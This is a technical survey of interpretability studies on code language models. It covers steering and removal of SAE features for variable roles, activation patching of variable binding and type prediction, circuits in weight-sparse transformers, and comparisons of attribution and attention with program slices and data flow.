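A role label can disappear because the program stops making sense, so the first column of results alone is not enough to show that the features control whether a model writes code with a given role. After the gatherer feature was removed in Gemma 3 4B, both programs parsed without errors in only 4 of 30 comparisons. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the most-wanted-holder feature eliminated the role in every eligible case, but so did removing at least one random feature.

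The last column compares the chosen features with random SAE features from the same layer, by how often the role disappeared and the program also passed its tests. The chosen features did slightly better in all three models, but every 95% confidence interval included zero. The same was true of steering, where the advantage was 0.9 to 1.9 points.

The low pass counts are partly due to weak models. Without any intervention, Gemma 3 4B solved only 14 of the 121 problems and Gemma 2 2B solved 33, so there were few correct programs to preserve. Gemma 3 12B solved 67, which makes its row the most informative. Even for that model, only 8% of cases produced a program that passed its tests and no longer contained the role.

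Steering had weaker effects than removal. For the five representative features in Gemma 2 2B, it produced the missing role in only 10% to 19% of cases. It did change some surface forms. For example, steering towards steppers made programs 20.3 percentage points more likely to contain a call to `range`, which often accompanies a stepper but doesn't define one. Steering also had a few striking successes, including a program that originally just returned 0 and became a working search for the most frequent item. Across 292 attempts in the two smaller models, eight programs went from failing to passing, and some of those still lacked the role that steering was meant to add. All six steered programs in a random sample failed.

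The researchers then tested whether weaker steering would avoid the damage. They compared probe directions with SAE directions at equal strength and allowed only strengths that lowered correctness by no more than five percentage points on a calibration set. In ten of eleven combinations of model and role, the best permitted strength was zero. In the eleventh, most-wanted holders in Gemma 2 2B, the probe direction produced the role in three of five programs, the SAE direction in four, and a random direction in one. Each of the three directions produced the role in one program that also passed its tests.

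### How much the steering result can bear

Random controls differ in what they hold constant. *SteerCheck* (2026) points out that a direction drawn at random from all dimensions matches the original intervention only in size, and it tests stricter alternatives, such as directions within the subspace where activations vary most. Random SAE features, like those in the role study, are stricter controls than arbitrary directions because the SAE learned them from real activations, but they may still disrupt the model more or less than the chosen feature.

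*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) controlled for this with random directions matched by how much they changed the model's output on unrelated prompts. Its steering directions targeted general behaviours unrelated to code and had an average effect of 0.124, while the controls had effects near zero. Steering can therefore outperform demanding controls, which makes the unclear advantage for variable roles more informative. A control matched for disruption would be especially useful in the removal experiments, where general damage is the main competing explanation.

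The choice of features may also be at fault. The researchers picked features that predicted roles, but Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that features which detect patterns in the input rarely have a strong effect on the output. Discarding features with little effect on output made their SAE steering two to three times as effective. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. So a model might use role information that these features don't control. Probe directions did no better in the small test that included them, but a direction that is good for reading a role may also have little effect on the output.

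The experiments use small, overlapping groups of problems, and three tests can't establish that a program is correct. The researchers can't fully reconstruct where their steering strengths came from, because 20 of the 22 values for the two smaller models don't match the file that should have determined them. Their records also don't show that they chose the five representative features before seeing the results, so they base their overall conclusions on all the features they tested. The steering experiments are therefore better evidence against reliable control than against the possibility that the models compute and use something like a role.

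## Replacing activations to test variable binding and type prediction

The steering experiments on variable roles had no single correct output to aim for. An interchange intervention on a program can have one, because running an edited program gives the exact answer that the intervention should produce. In this program, the last line asks for the value of `z`:

```
1  d = 2
2  a = d
3  b = 8
4  q = b
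5  z = q
6  #z:
```

The answer is 8, because the chain from `z` through `q` and `b` ends at the root value, the 8 on line 3. Changing that 8 to a 3 changes the correct answer to 3 and leaves every other token unchanged. If copying an activation from the run with the 3 into the run with the 8 makes the model answer 3, the model's answer depends on the root value at that point in the network.

Editing the text alone would reveal much less, because any model that answers both versions correctly will switch from 8 to 3, whatever route the number takes inside it. Copying activations one position and one layer at a time can show that route.

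### A transformer trained on chains of assignments

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* studies a transformer trained from scratch on 450,000 programs, each with 16 assignments and a query. Each assignment sets a one-letter variable to a digit or to the value of an earlier variable. The chain from the queried variable to its digit has one to four steps, and other chains act as distractors. With simpler programs, models could find the answer by picking the value of the longest chain, so the training programs contain several long chains.

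The finished model has 37.8 million parameters in 12 layers, with eight attention heads per layer, and answers more than 99.9% of unseen programs correctly. It went through three phases, which also appeared in five more training runs with different random seeds:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| up to 800 | about 12% | the answer is a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | jumps to 56% | the answer is often the digit on line 1 or 2 |
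| 34,000 to 105,400 | rises from 56% to over 99.9% | how to follow the chain |

The guess in the second phase works because the root values of long chains tend to be on early lines. In that phase, the model got over 90% of programs right when the answer was on line 1, and about 65% when it was on line 2.

To trace the root value through the finished model, the researchers copied the residual stream at one position and layer at a time. If the model follows the data flow of the example, the positions that matter should be the `8` on line 3, the `b` at the end of line 4, the `q` at the end of line 5, the `z` in the query, and the colon, where the model gives its answer. For most programs with answers on later lines, copying at these positions changed the answer, and the effect moved along the chain from layer to layer.

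They then copied the outputs of single heads, using only programs whose answer comes after line 2. One head in layer 6, with a smaller contribution from one in layer 7, carries the value over the first step of the chain. Three heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 handle the second and third steps, and three in layer 11 move the result to the colon. The layer 8 head contributes to both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model reuses a mechanism instead of learning one for each step.

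Chains of four steps fit this account less well. In these chains, the effect disappears after the second position, although the model still answers correctly. The value may be spread over several positions by then, so replacing one would not be enough.

The researchers also tested whether the model stores digits and variable names in different parts of the residual stream. They computed its principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, and trained classifiers to select the 10 that best predicted digits and the 26 that best predicted names. Swapping only the digit components between two runs produced the expected answer 92% of the time, and swapping only the name components did so 87% of the time.

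These successes change how to interpret the same model's poor probe results, mentioned earlier. The probes were used to read the current values of all 26 letters at the end of each line, and the best of them recovered the complete table in only 8.9% of cases. The complete table is a program fact, but answering the query requires only the values on the queried chain. The probe results correctly indicate that the model keeps no such table in an easily readable form, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that the model doesn't track variables at all.

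### A shortcut that survived training

If the example's first line were `b = 8`, with the rest of the chain further down, the program's data flow would be the same, but the model would handle it differently. For chains of two to four steps that start on line 1, the number moves directly to the colon in the first layer, without passing through `b`, `q` or `z`. Copying the activation at the colon just after that layer changed the answer more than 80% of the time, and continued to do so from the second phase to the end of training. The corresponding shortcut for line 2 faded.

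The researchers conclude that the model built its chain-following mechanism on top of the line 1 shortcut and overrides the shortcut only when necessary. So the model can produce a correct answer without following the program's data flow. A static analyser would correctly label `z` as dependent on `q` and `q` as dependent on `b`, but for these programs those labels don't describe how the model gets its answer.

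Testing on programs of unusual length can expose this, whereas accuracy on ordinary test programs can't, because both routes give the right digit there. When the researchers varied program length from 2 to 25 lines, accuracy stayed high for answers on line 2 or later. For answers on line 1, it fell sharply in programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The model also followed chains of up to 13 steps, though it had trained on at most four, as long as the answer was not on the first two lines.

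Averaging over all programs would have hidden the shortcut in the patching results too. The researchers found it because they reported results separately by the line where the answer appears.

### Heads that fetch a variable's type

Pretrained code models are harder to test because their training data is far more varied and nobody controlled which shortcuts it rewards. In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo began by generating programs in Python, Java and Go and searching three language models for attention heads that attend most strongly from a variable's name to the word for its type in every example. Each model had heads that did this in all three languages, even though their declaration syntax differs.

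Probes trained on the output of these heads identified the variable's type perfectly, and those trained on one language also worked on the others. To test whether the heads supply this information to the rest of the model, North and colleagues set their output to zero and reapplied probes that they had trained on the intact residual stream. All of the probes below had scored 1.00 before the change:

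| Language of the probe and the test | Llama 2 7B | GPT-J 6B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Java | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Go | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

When a probe was tested on a language it had not been trained on, accuracy fell from 0.72–1.00 to 0.20–0.75. North and colleagues suggest that the Java and Go probes could still rely on traces of each language's own syntax, while the information the languages share comes from the removed heads.

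This intervenes on the model, but the measured outcome is still a probe's accuracy. Zeroing several heads produces activations unlike those the probes were trained on, so accuracy could drop even if the activations still encoded the type in another form. Zeroing an equal number of other heads would show how much of the drop comes from general disruption, but North and colleagues report no such comparison. They also didn't measure whether zeroing the heads changed the code the models wrote. The shared heads are good evidence that one component handles declared types in several languages, but weaker evidence that the models rely on it.

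### Correcting mistaken type predictions

*Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* measures the own predictions of StarCoderBase, a code model with 1 or 7 billion parameters. The researchers took real Python and TypeScript files from GitHub, removed one type annotation from each, and kept the cases in which the model filled it in correctly. They then edited each file until the model predicted the wrong type, using only edits that don't change what the program does: renaming variables, renaming types, or deleting other annotations. In one file, renaming the parameter `config` to `__tmp0` was enough to change the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`, a made-up type.

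Each original and its edited version form a pair with the same correct answer. The researchers computed a steering vector at the position where the model predicts the type:

steering vector = average over all pairs of (activation on the original − activation on the edited version)

They added the vector at five neighbouring layers while the model read edited files from programs that had played no part in computing it. Accuracy on these files was 0% without steering, because the researchers had selected them for being wrong. The table gives the percentage corrected, with the result for a random vector in brackets:

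| Edit | 1B, Python | 1B, TypeScript | 7B, Python | 7B, TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rename types | 90 (10) | 75 (11) | 84 (7) | 69 (7) |
| delete other annotations | 48 (20) | 41 (31) | 49 (11) | 39 (18) |
| rename variables | 24 (17) | 29 (26) | 20 (11) | 26 (9) |
| all edits | 36 (16) | 51 (11) | 50 (10) | 40 (4) |

The vector is an average over many programs, with no type occurring more than 25 times, so it can't contain the right answer for any one of them. When steering corrects a prediction, the model must therefore get the specific type from the file it is reading. The researchers infer that the edits stop the model from recognising the task but leave its mechanism for predicting types intact.

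Vectors also worked across languages. One computed from TypeScript corrected 85% of the Python errors caused by renamed types, compared with 90% for Python's own vector. On files with all kinds of edits, the TypeScript vector corrected 27% of the errors, compared with 36% for Python's own. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the smaller model on Python files with renamed types, and it matched the accuracy of steering within one pass through the data.

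I find the explanation convincing for renamed types, where steering beat the random vector by 62 to 80 percentage points. It is much less convincing for renamed variables, where the advantage was 3 to 17 points and at least 71% of errors remained. If the model had been predicting the type from the variable's name, renaming would remove that evidence, and steering the model back toward its task couldn't restore it. The random vectors corrected up to 31% of errors, so some wrong predictions were probably so close that almost any perturbation could reverse them.

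Still, these effects are far larger than those of steering towards variable roles, which barely differed from those of random features. One reason may be that type prediction ends in a single word at a known position, while a role has to appear somewhere in a working program.

### Comments that contradict the code

Steering with an average can't show where a model keeps the information about a particular program. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, returned to copying activations between matched pairs, this time in pretrained models. They wrote 45 short Python functions whose comments and names agree with the code, then made two conflicting versions of each. A function modelled on one of theirs is:

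```
# True if n is even
def compute(n):
    return n % 2 == 0
```

Changing "even" to "odd" makes the comment wrong without affecting what the code returns. Changing the `0` to a `1` makes the code test for odd numbers while the comment still says "even". Each change keeps the number of tokens the same, so later positions line up between the two versions.

Four models had to predict the output of a call. These are the percentages that matched what the code returns:

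| Model | Comment and code agree | Comment or name changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9 | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 64.4 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8 | 35.6 | 33.3 |

The average drop was 39.7 points, and many of the wrong answers were the ones the misleading comment or name implied. The drop overstates how often such conflicts mislead models in general, because Abdelsalam and colleagues kept a pair only if at least one of the four models had answered the original correctly and followed the misleading cue in the conflicting version.

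For every pair, they copied the residual stream at each position and layer, in both directions, and measured how far the model's preference between the two possible answers moved:

recovery = (preference after copying − preference before) / (preference in the other run − preference before)

A recovery of 1 means copying one activation had the same effect as switching to the other version of the program. Median recovery was 1.01 at the changed word, peaking around layer 2, and 1.00 at the final position, peaking around layers 23 to 26.

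Values near 1 at these two places are almost inevitable, because copying the changed word's activation before any layer has processed it amounts to changing the word, and the final position's activation after the last layer alone determines the output. The results in between are more informative. Abdelsalam and colleagues looked for other positions with a recovery of at least 0.3 and found few, with a median of one per run and a mean of 3.67. The median recovery at these positions was 0.52, with peaks around layers 10 and 11.

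In one Qwen2.5 run, the comment was changed to say "odd" instead of "even", and the strongest intermediate position was the `0` in the code. The activation at that `0` therefore depended on the comment, although the comment doesn't affect what the code does. Data-flow analysis ignores comments, so it would have no label for this connection. The experiment doesn't establish what the activation contains, which could be the comment's claim about odd numbers or an answer the model has already worked out.

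The conflicts also affected the unit tests that the models wrote for these functions, where the share of assertions that passed fell by 18.5 to 43.9 points. Abdelsalam and colleagues repeated the patching on the expected values in these assertions and found a similar progression, with an added stage in the part of the test that the model had already written.

### Python circuits in weight-sparse transformers

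None of the experiments on pretrained models traced the computation down to individual neurons and weights. To make that easier, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Each neuron then has only a few connections for a person to read. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

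They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. One depends on the type of a variable:

```
current = set()
...
current
```

Here the model should continue with `.add`, but if the first line were `current = ""`, it should continue with `+=`. For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average value.

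For the set-or-string task, they describe a circuit with two attention heads. The first copies the name `current` into the position of `set()` or `""`. When `current` appears again, the second head uses the name to find that position and brings the type information forward. This resembles how a data-flow analyser looks up a variable's assignment.

Gao and colleagues required each circuit to meet a strict performance target on its own, which tests whether it is sufficient. When they removed the circuit and ran the rest of the model, performance collapsed, so the circuit is also necessary. Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error. The researchers spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits by hand and checked their descriptions with activation patching. They are most confident about the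 circuit for closing a string with a single or double quotation mark, and more tentative about the one for sets and strings.

A third circuit shows how a model variable can differ from the program fact it seems to represent. The task is to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply it is nested. The circuit computes the average number of opening brackets over the whole context and compares it with a threshold. On ordinary code this gives the same answer as tracking nesting depth, so the model appears to track depth. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make the model close a flat list with two brackets, and that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make it use only one. Both predictions were correct, and the long-list failure also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability.

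Successful predictions about new inputs are stronger evidence than good scores on the original task, because a wrong description of the circuit would probably not have led anyone to these failures. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing components at their average values is a weaker test than replacing them with values from arbitrary other inputs, and their circuits don't fully pass the stronger test.

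They also explain why they didn't rely on activation patching to find the circuits. In the set-or-string task, the two programs in a pair use the same variable name, so patching an activation that carries the name changes nothing and would miss the head that copies the name. Root-value patching has the same limitation. Changing an 8 to a 3 shows how the digit moves through the model, but not how the variable names direct it, because the names are identical in both runs. Swapping the name components separately, as in the variable-binding study, partly addresses this limitation.

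Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so this approach is unlikely to produce a frontier model. Gao and colleagues therefore trained some sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

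### When a patch opens an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that copying a single direction of an activation can produce exactly the predicted output even when the model doesn't use that direction to compute its answer. Swapping the whole activation avoids this problem.

Their smallest example is a network that returns whatever number it receives. It has three internal units. The first holds the input, but nothing reads it. The second is always 0, though the output would respond if it changed. The third holds the input and passes it on:

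output = 2 × second unit + third unit

Consider only the first two units, which form a plane, and copy the diagonal direction that weights them equally. This sets the sum of the two units to its value in the other run and leaves their difference unchanged. Copying from a run on 5 into a run on 1 gives:

| Run | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
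| on 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| on 1, with the diagonal copied from 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The sum must rise from 1 to 5 while the difference stays at 1, so the units become 3 and 2. The second unit is always 0 in a normal run, but the patch makes it nonzero. The output is 5, as if the diagonal stored the number. Copying either unit alone would have had no effect.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model had to complete sentences that introduce two people and then have one of them give something away, so the right final word is the other person's name. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until copying it has the desired effect on the output. They applied it to a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and to the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much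 of the model's preference for the right name each copy removed, with anything over 100% meaning that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average:

| What was copied | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| the direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| that direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| the whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that no later computation uses, and copying the whole activation slightly helped the model give the right name. In the residual stream, where a part counts as unused if the three heads that matter most for the task ignore it, all three copies had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, since everything that earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it.

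Researchers disagree about whether the feed-forward result should be called an illusion. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer could contain two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel out, and that the patch could disturb only one of them. In their three-unit network, choosing different axes even makes the diagonal the direction that carries the signal. But they think cancellation is unlikely in real models, partly because they found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

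In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that it can include intuitive and desirable explanations, so the proposed test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Wu and colleagues still credit the examples with advancing the field.

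The reply gives a good reason not to reject a direction just because part of it is unread. But under either definition, the −8% result for the whole activation is evidence against the claim that the feed-forward layer carries the names' positions in normal runs.

Most of the patching results on programs are less exposed to this problem. The root-value and comment experiments copied the entire residual stream at a position, so the copied vector was always one the model had produced. The swaps of 10 and 26 components are more vulnerable because they combine parts of two activations into one that may never occur naturally. However, these swaps were made in the residual stream, at positions where copying the whole activation had also changed the answer. Checking such a result against a known mechanism would require a different kind of network, such as one trained with interchange interventions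 to follow a chosen algorithm.

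## Comparing attribution and attention with data dependence

Attribution scores every token in a program by how much it contributed to the model's answer, so unlike patching, it doesn't need a pair of runs or some idea of where to look. On ordinary text, nobody knows what the scores should be. For a program, an analyser can work out which tokens the correct answer depends on, and that list could serve as a reference.

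### Scoring an attribution against a slice

A backward program slice contains every statement that can affect the value of a chosen variable at a chosen line. To find it, an analyser starts at that line and follows data and control dependences backwards until it finds no new statements.

```
1  price = 6
2  count = 2
3  limit = 9
4  cost = price * count
5  spare = limit + 1
6  print(cost)
```

Line 6 reads `cost` from line 4, which reads `price` and `count` from lines 1 and 2. The slice for `cost` at line 6 is therefore lines 1, 2, 4 and 6. Changing the 9 on line 3 to any other number leaves the output at 12.

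The simplest gradient attribution multiplies each input by the slope of the output f with respect to that input:

gradient-times-input score = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrated gradients instead multiplies the input's distance from the baseline by the average slope along the line between them.

Suppose a network receives the program's numbers directly and computes `price * count` exactly. The slope is 2 for `price` and 6 for `count`, so gradient-times-input gives each of them a score of 12, and the scores add up to 24, twice the output. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline to the input. With a baseline of zero, the slope for `price` rises from 0 to 2 and averages 1, which gives a score of 6. The score for `count` is also 6, so the total equals the output of 12, as completeness requires. Both methods give `limit` a score of 0.

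For a language model, the software adds up the scores of all the numbers in a token's vector. The results are rarely so tidy. These scores are invented:

| Token | `6` | `2` | `9` | `*` | `+` | `1` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| In the slice? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |

With a cutoff of 0.15, the method reports `6`, `9` and `*`. The `6` and `*` are in the slice, but the `9` appears to be a mistake. The slice contains three of the six tokens, so precision and recall are both 2/3. Picking tokens at random would give a precision of 1/2 on average.

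### Whose mistake is it?

Blaming the method for the `9` requires assuming that the slice is complete, that the model's answer depends only on tokens the program's answer depends on, and that a token with no influence on the model should get a low score.

A slice's completeness depends on the analyser, which may fail to produce any slice for longer programs. In *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) used Joern on 820 programs of 300 to 600 lines, and it could slice only 152. Trained slicers are an alternative, but they add their own errors. The best one in *Static Program Slicing Using Language Models With Dataflow-Aware Pretraining and Constrained Decoding* (2026) exactly reproduced 92.20% of Java slices and 83.15% of Python slices.

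The premise about the model's answer is the weakest. Rong and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B whether assertions about Java programs were true. On one benchmark, it was right 83.11% of the time. They then inserted dead code, which has no effect on the result, and ran each new version to confirm that it behaved the same. Accuracy fell to 66.08%. The dead code, or the length it added, must have changed many of the model's answers even though it belongs to no slice. For those programs, an accurate attribution method may well give the dead code a high score, and a comparison with the slice would count this as an error.

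*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a single surprising explanation isn't enough to tell whether the method failed or correctly exposed a fault in the model. The same applies to low scores inside the slice. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) warns that networks may ignore features that the designers of a synthetic dataset made important. If a model ignores the `6`, the method should give the `6` a low score.

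The premise about low scores is reasonable, but it requires a way to identify which tokens influence the model, which a slice doesn't provide.

### Edits that separate the method from the model

An edit can provide it, if the researcher knows its effect on the program and, like Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, measures its effect on the model. In the example, changing the 9 to a 5 leaves the program's output at 12. The model's answer can then settle who is at fault:

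| Model's answer after the edit | Score of the `9` | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| changes | high | the method correctly reports a mistake by the model |
| changes | near zero | the method missed an influence |
| stays the same | high | the method reports an influence that isn't there |
| stays the same | near zero | the method is right, and the model ignores the `9` as it should |

The model's probability for its answer is a better measure than the answer alone, because an edit may lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the top answer. Changing the `6` to a `7` makes the program print 14. If the model still answers 12 with the same probability, a low score for the `6` was correct.

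The edited program should also be one the model can handle. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of a faithful attribution, which must predict the effects of interventions, limited to those the model's training covered. Replacing one digit with another easily meets this requirement, but deleting the digit leaves a syntax error, and the error's effect on the model's output could be mistaken for the digit's importance.

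Editing one value at a time fails when a program contains the same information twice. In `print(max(5, 5))`, lowering either 5 to 3 leaves the output at 5, which would suggest that neither number matters. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in software that inserts data into prompts for a language model, where the task was to identify which pieces of data reached the model's output. When content was duplicated, removing one piece at a time gave an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.69. Editing both copies together would avoid the problem but would require testing many more combinations.

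Gradients have a different weakness, which is that they tend to shrink as the model becomes more confident. If p is the probability of the model's answer, the gradient of log p contains a factor of 1 − p. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 shrinks this factor fiftyfold, and Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B was more than 99% confident in one in five outputs. The factor is the same for every token in a prompt, so it doesn't affect how tokens rank within one program, but it makes a fixed cutoff unreliable across programs. Integrated gradients is less affected because its path usually passes through inputs on which the model is unsure.

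### Known faulty lines as a reference

There seem to be no studies from 2025 or 2026 that score token attributions directly against slices. The nearest match uses known security flaws. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, trained three models to flag vulnerable C and C++ functions, then asked whether the lines that drove each prediction were the flawed ones. They scored tokens by attention, by integrated gradients and by AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the network by fixed rules. They added up the scores in each line, rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1, and computed:

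alignment = sum over lines of min(relevance, label) / sum over lines of max(relevance, label)

The label is 1 for a flawed line and 0 for any other. These are the results for the models trained and tested on the BigVul dataset:

| Model | F1 at flagging functions | Attention, first layer | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
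| CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.078 | 0.078 |

Pintore and colleagues conclude that the models mostly rely on lines that are not vulnerable. In one example that supports this, an unchecked `strcpy` causes the flaw, but a detector trained on another dataset, Devign, gave high relevance to a `memcpy` line. In Devign's 10,018 vulnerable functions, `memcpy` appears 766 times, while `strcpy` appears in only 36 functions, so the detector could have learned to associate `memcpy` with danger.

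The low scores in the table are weaker evidence than they look. If a method gives the one flawed line in a 20-line function a relevance of 1 and every other line 0.3, it ranks the right line first by a wide margin, but its alignment is only 1 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or 0.15. The study has no random baseline to show what a poor score would be. The models also read only the first 510 tokens of each function, which truncated about 40% of the vulnerable functions, perhaps before the flawed line in some cases.

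The labels also cover less code than a slice. A `strcpy` overflows only if the destination is too small, so a detector that based its prediction on the flaw itself would also use the line that allocates the memory, and the metric would penalise it for doing so. *UntrustVul* (2025) distinguishes plausible explanations, which highlight lines relevant to the vulnerability, from faithful ones, which describe the model's reasoning. Pintore and colleagues measure plausibility. Replacing the `memcpy` call with a safe equivalent and rerunning the detector would show whether the call's high relevance was faithful.

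### Attention compared with syntax and data flow

Attention weights connect pairs of tokens, so researchers can compare them with the edges of a syntax tree or data-flow graph. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the result of this comparison depends on two choices that earlier studies had made with little justification. Those studies counted an attention weight as a link only if it was above 0.3, and they focused on the heads with the best precision.

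The attention weights that a token assigns add up to 1, so at most three can exceed the 0.3 cutoff. If a token has syntactic relations with ten others, a head can therefore recover no more than three of them. The cutoff discarded over 99.5% of attention values. Precision stayed high because neighbouring tokens on a line are nearly always related, so even a head that attends only to the next token scores well.

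Anand and colleagues instead chose heads by F-score, which was usually highest with a cutoff of 0.05. They tested models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters on 3,000 Python programs. The attention maps recovered 30% to 40% of syntactic relations and about half of data-flow relations. Wan and colleagues had reported in 2022 that the last two layers capture syntax best, but with the new settings, the deeper layers of encoder-only models such as CodeBERT did worse.

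The missing links were mostly between syntactic tokens and identifiers. In `if ignore is None`, the keyword `if` attended to `is` but not to `ignore`, the variable that decides the branch. Larger models did worse than smaller ones, and Anand and colleagues suggested that this could be a fundamental limitation of transformers on code.

Their percentages describe only the best single head in each layer, and other heads may capture the relations it misses. Later results also make a fundamental limitation unlikely. The transformer trained on chains of assignments uses its attention heads to track data flow almost without error, and North and colleagues found heads in models of up to 7 billion parameters that link a variable's name to its declared type.

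The fixed cutoff may partly explain the poor results for large models. Many language models put a large share of their attention on a few tokens regardless of content, a pattern called an attention sink. *SLASH the Sink* (2026) gave models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 descriptions of graphs and found heads whose attention matched the graph's true structure, but the sink left little weight for that structure. Nobody seems to have repeated the code comparison while correcting for attention sinks.

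Even a perfect cutoff would not turn attention into data flow. A head's output at position t is a weighted sum of value vectors, and Xu and colleagues proved a bound on how much a small change at an earlier position s can alter it:

change in output at t ≤ attention from t to s × c × change at s

Here c depends on the head's weights and activations. To a first approximation, a token that gets no attention therefore has no influence through that head. But a token that gets attention doesn't necessarily have influence. A token with an attention weight of 0.9 and a value vector of zero contributes nothing, while one with a weight of 0.01 and a value of 500 contributes 5. Xu and colleagues also proved that weak attention doesn't rule out influence. Their tool learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate that an input was used. On three transformers, it beat the best of seven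 other methods by 4.5 to 6.2 points of F1, averaged over inputs that reached the output and inputs that didn't.

Rong and colleagues changed attention as well as measuring it. They built a slice for each program and increased the attention from selected late-layer heads to the slice's tokens while the model wrote its answer. On the programs with dead code, accuracy recovered from 66.08% to 77.15%. The intervention didn't help when they had rewritten arithmetic or inverted branches, which makes sense because those changes alter how an expression looks but not its dependences.

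This is causal evidence that attention affects the answers, but it is less clear that the slice itself helped. The experiment compared steering with a prompt that pointed to the same tokens, but did not test steering towards random code tokens. On programs from the same benchmark with renamed variables, steering raised accuracy to 85.48%, above the score on the original code, so some of the benefit may come from directing attention to code of any kind.

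### Correctness labels and attribution graphs

An attribution graph extends attribution from input tokens to the model's intermediate steps. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao et al., 2026) used such graphs to predict whether code is correct without running it. It replaced each feed-forward layer of Gemma 2 2B with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reproduces the layer's output from a few active features. The weight of an edge between two features is the source feature's activation multiplied by a gradient, with attention patterns held fixed. Attribution patching, a fast way to score components when looking for circuits, uses a similar product.

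The model wrote solutions to simple problems in Python, Java and C++, and He and colleagues built one graph per line. They reduced each graph to summary statistics, such as the number of nodes, the total edge weight and how strongly the graph depends on a few hubs. A classifier then predicted from these whether the line was correct:

| Language | AUROC | Best baseline | Best AUROC after training on another language |
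|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.799 | 0.514 | 0.554 |
| Java | 0.681 | 0.575 | 0.622 |
| C++ | 0.722 | 0.591 | 0.593 |

The last column suggests that most of what the classifier learns is specific to one language, although He and colleagues describe the signals as robust across languages. The baselines are also easy to beat, because they measure the model's confidence or how its activations change between layers, and none is a classifier trained on simple properties of the code.

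That omission matters because later lines are more likely to be labeled wrong. GPT-4o labeled each line, with instructions to mark every line after the first violation of the task's requirements as wrong too. If 20 of 100 five-line programs contain a violation, and it is equally likely to begin on any line, the number of lines labeled wrong rises from 4 on line 1 to 20 on line 5. A classifier that uses only the line number would then get an AUROC of 0.65. The statistics in *CodeCircuit* include the total number of active features, which should grow as the text gets longer, so the classifier could partly be detecting the line's position.

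*CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with better controls. It predicted whether whole solutions pass functional tests, using statistics on how strongly attention connects the code to the prompt. Solutions to the same problem never appeared in both the training and test data. Longer solutions were less often correct, and the baselines included length. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on HumanEval, solution length alone had an AUROC of 0.585, the best competing attention method 0.817 and *CodeTD* 0.864. This is good evidence that attention carries information about correctness beyond length.

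The classifier's accuracy is not evidence for any particular reading of the attention maps. Voronkova and colleagues describe a higher value of their main statistic as greater dissimilarity between prompt and code in one place, and a low value as a sign that the code is detached from the prompt in another. Only one of these descriptions can be right, but the accuracy is the same either way, because the classifier learns from the labels which class higher values indicate.

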